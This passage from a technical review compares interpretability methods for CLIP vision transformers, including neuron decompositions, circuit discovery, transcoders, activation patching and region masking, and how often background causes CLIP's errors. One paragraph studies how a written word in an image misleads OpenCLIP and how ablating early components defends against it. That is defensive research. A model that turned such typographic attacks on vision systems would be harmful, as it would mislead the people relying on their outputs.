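summed over neurons, later layers and heads. The neuron map uses the second-order directions only to choose the neurons. It then averages p(i,l,n) and leaves out both the attention weights and the fixed paths. A neuron that pushes the image vector away from "dog" can also be among the 200, since the choice ignores the sign, and its activations then count in favour of the dog.

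If a photograph shows two dogs and the class token attends to only one of them, the same neurons will probably be active on both. The neuron map then outlines both dogs, which is correct as a segmentation, even though nearly all of the score comes from one. Leaving out attention may be why the neuron map covers whole objects so well, but it also means the map's values can't be read as shares of the CLIP score.

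### Paths that remain outside

The second-order formula holds attention weights fixed at their values from the original run. But a neuron's output also enters the queries and keys of later heads, so it can change what those heads attend to. The register neurons that produce CLIP's high-norm tokens are a likely example. Jiang and colleagues found that the network works normally when an attention bias provides the same effect as the token, which suggests that these neurons matter mainly because they redirect attention. If later value matrices cancel most of what these neurons write, their second-order effects could be small even though CLIP depends on them.

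Neurons can also affect one another. A neuron in a later layer may become active only when two earlier ones write to the same position. If each supplies 0.6 and the later neuron needs 1, removing either one deactivates it, and no way of dividing its output between the two is more correct than another. Gandelsman and colleagues say they did not analyse the effects on attention or the interactions between neurons.

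The formula also leaves out longer paths, because it covers only those through a single head. For example, a head in layer 10 can move a neuron's output from one patch position to another, where a head in layer 11 picks it up and carries it to the class token. In ViT-B/32, a neuron in layer 9 has 24 later heads and 144 possible pairs of heads in different later layers. A neuron in the first layer has 132 later heads and 7,920 pairs, besides longer chains and paths through later MLP blocks. A neuron in layer 10 has no such pairs, so the formula covers its routes to the output almost completely. For early layers, the formula covers only a small fraction of the routes, so the small second-order effects measured there are not evidence that those layers do little.

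## What do methods that trace or intervene across layers find?

Researchers have tried two ways to account for the longer routes that the second-order formula leaves out. Some trace information from component to component. Others change a region of the image, or the vectors at its positions, then run the later layers and measure the output, as CIGMA did by covering the background.

### Attention rollout

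Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced for language models in 2020, was an early attempt at tracing across layers. For each layer, it averages the attention weights of all heads, adds a term for what stays in the residual stream, and rescales the result so that the weights on each position's sources add up to 1. Multiplying these matrices across all layers gives each patch a share in the final class token.

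Rollout uses the attention weights but not the contents of the vectors. In the two-patch example, it would assign 40% to the background, although 71% of the output originated there. It also produces the same map for every text, so it can't separate evidence for "duck" from evidence for "lake". *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2026) uses attention heatmaps only to describe how the encoder changes during further training, not to explain its decisions.

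### Finding the connections that recognize an object

*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, April 2026) uses a method called Visual Circuit Discovery (Vi-CD) to look for circuits, which are small sets of connections between components that are enough to reproduce a behaviour such as recognizing zebras. Each connection, or edge, runs from an attention head or MLP block to a later block that reads its output from the residual stream. Because all heads in a layer share one input, a network with 12 layers of 12 heads has 2,041 edges, compared with 11,611 if each head had its own input.

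The search goes through these steps:

1. Take 128 images of one class that the network classifies correctly. In a copy of each image, cut out the object and let an inpainting model fill the gap with plausible scenery.
2. Run the network on both versions and store what every component writes.
3. Replace what one edge carries with its value from the inpainted version, and recompute everything downstream.
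4. If the score for the class changes by less than a threshold, remove the edge from the circuit and leave the inpainted value in place. Then try the next edge.

Each component v therefore receives

input(v) = Σ r(u, original) + Σ r(u, inpainted)

where r(u, ·) is what an earlier component u writes for that version of the image. The first sum runs over the edges still in the circuit and the second over those already removed. Attention weights and normalization scales adjust at every step, so the method covers paths of any length.

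On a ViT-B trained with ImageNet labels, circuits with fewer than 10% of the edges kept nearly all of the model's accuracy. They were about ten times smaller than equally accurate circuits from the best gradient-based method in the comparison. Results were similar for OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32. Accuracy was measured on images of the target class, so a circuit that favoured that class on every image would also score well. Żukowska and colleagues partly address this by showing that the combined circuits of two classes can tell those classes apart.

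Of the edges found in either of two circuits built from different images of the same class, 60% to 80% were in both. Several overlapping sets of connections can evidently do the same job, so an edge's absence from a circuit doesn't show that the network never uses it.

The circuits can't show how much CLIP relies on the background, because both versions of each image have the same background. Suppose a duck adds 0.02 to the "duck" score's lead over another class, and the lake adds 0.05. The edge carrying the lake's contribution has the same value in both runs, so replacing one value with the other changes nothing and Vi-CD removes the edge. The circuit then contains only the duck's edge, although most of the lead comes from the lake. Żukowska and colleagues chose this design to find paths that recognize objects. Finding the background's paths would require copies that keep the object and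 replace the background.

They also used Vi-CD to find the edges that let a written word mislead OpenCLIP. For each sending component in the circuit, they computed the average difference between its outputs with and without the word, then subtracted that difference from its output. On images with large words, this reduced how often OpenCLIP chose the written class from 39.1% to 2.8% and raised accuracy from 34.7% to 50.0%.

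Żukowska and colleagues had set the strength of the intervention to cut the attack's success by 90%, so the more informative result is how much accuracy fell on clean images. It fell by only 1.2 points, though it fell by 7.2 when they did the same for words along the image border. Intervening only in early layers already worked, and random circuits of the same size didn't have this effect. A written word therefore influences CLIP through early components whose direct terms hardly affect its classifications.

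### Replacing MLP blocks with transcoders

Vi-CD treats each MLP block as a single unit. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, split the blocks' outputs into simpler features. A transcoder is a small network trained to imitate an MLP block using a few active features at a time. Their cross-layer version, from April 2026, rebuilds the output of each block from features of its own layer and all earlier ones:

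ŷ(j) = Σᵢ z(i) · D(i, j), with i running from 1 to j

Here z(i) holds the features computed from the input to the MLP block of layer i, D(i, j) is a learned matrix, and ŷ(j) approximates block j's output. In CLIP's ViT-B models, every layer has 12,288 features. In the variant shown below, at most 128 are active at any position.

Chatzoudis and colleagues tested the imitations by replacing the MLP blocks with them and letting the errors accumulate through the network. The table gives zero-shot accuracy on 100 ImageNet categories.

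| MLP outputs replaced | ViT-B/32 (%) | ViT-B/16 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.42 | 84.34 |
| All 12 layers, class token only | 80.86 | 84.02 |
| Last 5 layers, all positions | 80.44 | 84.32 |
| All 12 layers, all positions | 68.90 | 80.94 |

The second row is an easy test, because the outputs that CLIP's MLP blocks add to the class token vary little between images. Replacing the outputs at the patch positions as well is a harder test, because later attention heads use them, and it lowered the ViT-B/32's score by more than 11 points.

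The sum also gives every earlier layer a share in each reconstructed output. The block's own layer has most of the share at patch positions, while many layers divide it for the class token. When Chatzoudis and colleagues removed the highest-scoring layer's share from the reconstruction of the last block, the ViT-B/32's accuracy fell from 80.54% to 74.94%. When they kept only the four highest shares, accuracy was 80.56%.

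These shares describe the transcoder's imitation of CLIP, and CLIP itself may work differently. The residual stream keeps content from earlier layers, so the transcoder can often read the same information from several layers, and the layer it uses depends on training. Ordinary transcoders, which use only the block's own layer, did about as well, reaching 70.10% when they replaced all blocks of the ViT-B/32 at all positions. Unlike mean-ablation, removing a share also deletes the part of it that is the same for every image, so the loss of accuracy may overstate the share's importance.

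The method doesn't yet divide a score between object and background either. Transcoders work on one position at a time and leave attention unchanged, so they can't show which patches supplied the information at that position. Chatzoudis and colleagues list adding attention heads as future work.

### Circuits made of features

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) avoids modelling attention and MLP blocks separately. It trains a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream of every layer. This is a network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few features out of thousands, such as "green colour" or "round fruit". The method then averages each feature over all positions and estimates how strongly a feature u in one layer affects the output through a feature d in the next:

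I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u′)

where m is the score of the class and u′ is the feature's median value over the dataset. Starting from the last layer, the search keeps the features with the largest effects, then the features that most affect those, and so on down to the first layer.

The paper measures how much of the class score a circuit reproduces, averaged over circuits of different sizes. For CLIP, random features reached 27.0%. The basic method reached 50.7%, selecting features by their edges raised this to 52.2%, and correcting the gradients raised it to 82.3%. In a stricter test, switching off features in one layer of the circuit reduced the activation of the circuit's later features by 53.8% on average, so nearly half of that activation must have come from elsewhere.

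One published circuit shows a vision transformer using an incidental cue. The network was trained on ImageNet labels, and its feature for "freight car" drew on features for containers, wheels and graffiti. For each of several classes, the researchers ablated the feature they had identified as misleading. This made the network better at distinguishing images of the class from images with only the misleading cue (AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.904), while ImageNet accuracy hardly changed, falling from 84.9% to 84.8%.

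This example shows why a circuit of features can't replace a map. Graffiti on a freight car lies inside the car's outline, so a mask would count its contribution as part of the object. The circuit lists graffiti as a separate cue, but it averages over positions and so doesn't show where the graffiti was. The example doesn't show that CLIP uses graffiti in the same way.

### Fixed attention weights and gradients

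Holding attention weights and normalization scales at their recorded values makes the steps between MLP blocks linear. A researcher can then recover the exact output from a single run of the network by multiplying the effects along each path and adding the results.

The calculation misses every change in attention, such as when a lake raises the attention weight on a position showing a bird. If the scale is held fixed, it also misses how the remaining terms grow when one is removed.

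An ordinary gradient accounts for changes in attention, but it can badly underestimate their effect. When an attention weight is already close to 1, small changes in the scores barely affect it. Suppose a head splits its attention between a duck's position, whose value is 1, and another position, whose value is 0. With the lake in the picture, the duck's score before the softmax is 6 higher than the other position's. Without the lake, the two scores are equal, so deleting it lowers the head's output from 0.998 to 0.5. Multiplying the gradient at the original scores by the change of 6 predicts a drop of only 0.015.

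Holding some quantities constant can still give better estimates than plain gradients. The gradient correction in the residual replacement model removes some backward gradient paths and rescales others. Removing a path treats whatever lies on it as constant, which ignores part of the network's response but also suppresses noise. In CLIP, removing paths accounted for most of the improvement from 50.7 to 82.3%. Vi-CD needs no such approximation because it reruns the network, but it has to test every edge separately, and the effects it measures don't add up to the output.

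### Inserting patch states into a blank image

*Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, first posted in March 2026) describes CAAP, a method that intervenes on the vectors at a patch's position. CAAP runs the network on the photograph and on a blank white image. It then repeats the blank run, but inserts the photograph's vectors at one patch and its eight neighbours throughout the first two thirds of the layers (layers 1 to 16 in CLIP's ViT-L/14). The remaining layers process the inserted vectors in their blank surroundings, and the resulting class score becomes the patch's value on the attribution map.

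Izadi and colleagues stop at two thirds because of how attention changes with depth. In CLIP's ViT-L/14, they found that attention from positions on an object becomes more concentrated on other positions on the same object until about the middle layers, then shifts towards the background. Inserting vectors from later layers also made the maps less faithful. The attention pattern is direct evidence that information crosses the object's outline more in CLIP's late layers, although some may cross earlier.

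Faithfulness was tested by covering pixels from the highest map value down (deletion) and by uncovering them in the same order on a blurred image (insertion). The gap is the insertion result minus the deletion result, and a larger gap is better. Pointing accuracy is the share of images whose highest map value lies on the object.

| Map, CLIP ViT-L/14 | Gap between insertion and deletion | Pointing accuracy (%) |
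|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 4.8 | 32.8 |
| GradCAM | 26.5 | 56.3 |
| Libra IxG+ (corrected gradients) | 31.0 | 36.7 |
| CAAP | 41.5 | 74.2 |

CAAP clearly leads on both measures. The pointing results come from only 128 images, but an 18-point lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

A blank image with one small block of real content is unlike anything in the training data, and Izadi and colleagues acknowledge that the inserted vectors create unusual combinations of activations. Faithfulness hardly changed when they compared white, black, average-coloured, noisy and blurred blanks. But all five lack a scene, so the comparison can't show whether the missing scene distorts the results.

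CAAP also doesn't trace information back to its origin. If a position on a duck has taken in information about the lake by layer 16, CAAP copies that information into the blank image too, and the map attributes its effect to the duck. CAAP adds the effect of the patch's vectors on later layers to what the direct decomposition measures. But it mostly loses the lake's influence on how much attention the duck receives, because almost every position the class token can attend to is now blank.

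### Masking clusters of patches

CCI (Concept Cluster Importance), the method in *Concept Regions Matter*, removes whole regions instead of inserting single patches. It sorts the patch vectors into seven clusters by similarity, so that the sky may form one cluster and a bird another. For each cluster k, it blocks attention to the cluster's positions by setting their attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax. It then computes the CLIP score again. A cluster's weight on the map is its share of all the drops:

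w(k) = [S − S(k)] / Σⱼ [S − S(j)]

where S is the original score and S(k) the score with cluster k blocked. Blocking attention avoids having to choose a replacement for the pixels, but the remaining positions still receive more attention than they normally would.

How much of the indirect effect CCI captures depends on where it blocks attention, and the published descriptions are inconsistent. The formula blocks every position from attending to the cluster, in every layer. The accompanying text mentions only the class token. The supplement to *Concept Regions Matter* attributes the method's speed to applying the mask only in the last block.

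| Attention blocked | How the region can still affect the image vector |
|---|---|
| From all positions, in every layer | No route remains |
| From the class token, in every layer | Other positions read the region and pass its content on |
| In the last block only | Earlier layers have already moved its content |

Only the first version removes the region completely. The third would leave out nearly all the indirect effects.

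This uncertainty affects the only comparison these studies make with the direct decomposition. On misclassified Waterbirds images, CCI's maps had an average value of 0.164 on the background, against 0.042 for the maps from Gandelsman and colleagues' method. This could be because CCI captured background information that had moved to positions on the bird, unless its mask applies only in the last block. The difference could also arise because CCI gives a whole cluster the same value, which spreads its maps over larger areas. The main experiments with Vi-CD, transcoders, the residual replacement model and CAAP don't include the direct decomposition as a baseline.

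CCI did very well in deletion and insertion tests with a ViT-B/16. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve as pixels change to noise (deletion) or appear on a blank canvas (insertion).

| Map | Deletion, ImageNet (lower is better) | Insertion, ImageNet (higher is better) | Deletion, COCO image search (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.408 | 0.280 | 0.195 |
| GradCAM | 0.342 | 0.268 | 0.172 |
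| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 | 0.125 |
| CCI | 0.181 | 0.418 | 0.065 |

Part of this lead may come from the method's similarity to the test, since both remove image regions and measure the loss. Clusters also make the test remove connected regions, whereas a patchy map leaves fragments by which CLIP may still recognize the object. Bousselham and colleagues' covering test gave the position map an area of 15.10 on a percentage scale, compared with 18.1 for CCI in its own test. Lower is better, but the two figures don't show which map is more faithful, because the first test covered up to 90% of the pixels and CCI's only about half.

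The choice of replacement affects both what is being compared and the result. Suppose a photograph of a duck on a lake scores 0.25 for "duck", 0.15 with noise over the duck, and 0.19 with the duck inpainted as water. The duck's effect is 0.10 relative to noise, which may itself lower the score, and 0.06 relative to a lake without a duck. Inpainting gives the more natural image, but the added water may itself suggest a duck.

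### When object and background count only together

Some effects depend on how image regions combine. A blurred yellow dot could be many things, and an empty tennis court doesn't show a ball, but a blurred yellow dot on a tennis court is probably a tennis ball. The table gives hypothetical CLIP scores for "tennis ball" in this case and in the opposite case, where either region is enough.

| Visible regions | Needed together | Either is enough |
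|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Object only | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Background only | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In both cases, the two regions together raise the score by 0.20. When both are required, removing either one lowers the score by the full 0.20, so the two losses add up to 0.40, and adding either one alone to a blank image doesn't raise the score. When either region is enough, removing one doesn't change the score, and adding one to a blank image raises it by 0.20.

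One can always force the shares to add up to 0.20. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, does this by averaging a region's effect over every order in which the regions could appear. It gives the ball and the court 0.10 each whether the score needs both regions or either is enough, so it doesn't show whether the ball can raise the score without the court. CCI's formula gives each region half when the score needs both. When either is enough, every drop is zero and the formula is undefined.

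Izadi and colleagues argue that inserting internal vectors preserves such interactions, because each vector already contains information from other patches. If the dot's position has combined the dot with the court by layer 16, CAAP can detect the effect, but it assigns the entire effect to the dot's position, as the direct decomposition might. With two regions, reporting the scores for all four combinations avoids having to choose how to assign the effect. CCI's seven clusters would require 128 scores.

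### How many errors come from the background?

*Concept Regions Matter* uses CCI to sort CLIP's errors. An automatic segmentation tool outlines the foreground objects. If the map for the predicted class overlaps more with the background than with these objects, the error counts as background-driven. For the remaining errors, GPT-4o judges whether the predicted and correct classes look alike, using only their names.

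The background drove 9.1% of the errors CLIP's ViT-B/16 made on ImageNet, while 46.6% were confusions between similar classes. COVAR, a dataset built to vary the background systematically, starts from 50 images in each of 33 ImageNet classes. An image editor was used to place each object in front of 20 backgrounds, giving 33,000 images, and further changes such as shrinking, rotating or cropping brought the total to 396,000. The last column in the table is the product of the other two.

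| Images | Misclassified (%) | Background-driven share of errors (%) | Background-driven errors among all images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterAnimal, usual surroundings | 32.1 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| CounterAnimal, unusual surroundings | 46.6 | 7.3 | 3.4 |
| COVAR, new backgrounds | 47.8 | 15.6 | 7.5 |
| COVAR, smaller objects | 75.0 | 33.9 | 25.4 |

On CounterAnimal, the background-driven share of errors is nearly the same in both parts of the dataset. The paper concludes that accuracy falls in unusual surroundings mostly for other reasons, such as pose and similar species. Background-driven errors do increase as a percentage of all images, but only by 1.4 points, about a tenth of the 14.5-point difference in error rates.

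With new backgrounds, the share of errors driven by the background ranged from 14.0 to 36.0% across the study's 18 CLIP-type models, and larger models didn't reliably do better. The paper recommends smaller patches because a ViT-B/16 had a lower share than a ViT-B/32 trained on the same data (14.2 against 23.6%). In OpenAI's models, however, the ViT-B/32 had the slightly lower share (14.0 against 15.6%).

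The high figure for small objects may partly reflect how the method assigns errors. A ViT-B/16 has 196 patches, so seven clusters average 28 patches each. Suppose an object covers three patches and shares a cluster with 25 patches of background. If the map puts all its weight on that cluster, the cluster's IoU is 0.11 with the object and 0.13 with the background. The error would count as background-driven even if the object alone had caused it.

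For COVAR's new backgrounds, the method probably misses many errors caused by the background instead. The new backgrounds lowered the ViT-B/16's accuracy by 23.8 points, to 52.2%, so at least about half of its errors must be on edited versions of photographs it had classified correctly. The maps attribute only 15.6% of the errors to the background.

The discrepancy could arise partly because the map covers only the class CLIP chose, whereas an error depends on the difference between two scores. Suppose a chimpanzee in a forest scores 0.26 for "chimpanzee" and 0.25 for "siamang", another ape. In a living room, the missing forest lowers only the first score, to 0.24. CLIP now predicts "siamang", and the map for "siamang" highlights the ape. The error then counts as a confusion between similar animals, although the new background caused it.

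The editing itself may also have caused some of the errors. In one study, 41 participants rated how well the edited images preserved the main object at 4.86 out of 5, so damage to the objects probably explains few of the errors. But CLIP may respond to traces of editing that people don't notice. Giving each object a newly generated background of its usual kind would show how much the editing alone lowers accuracy.
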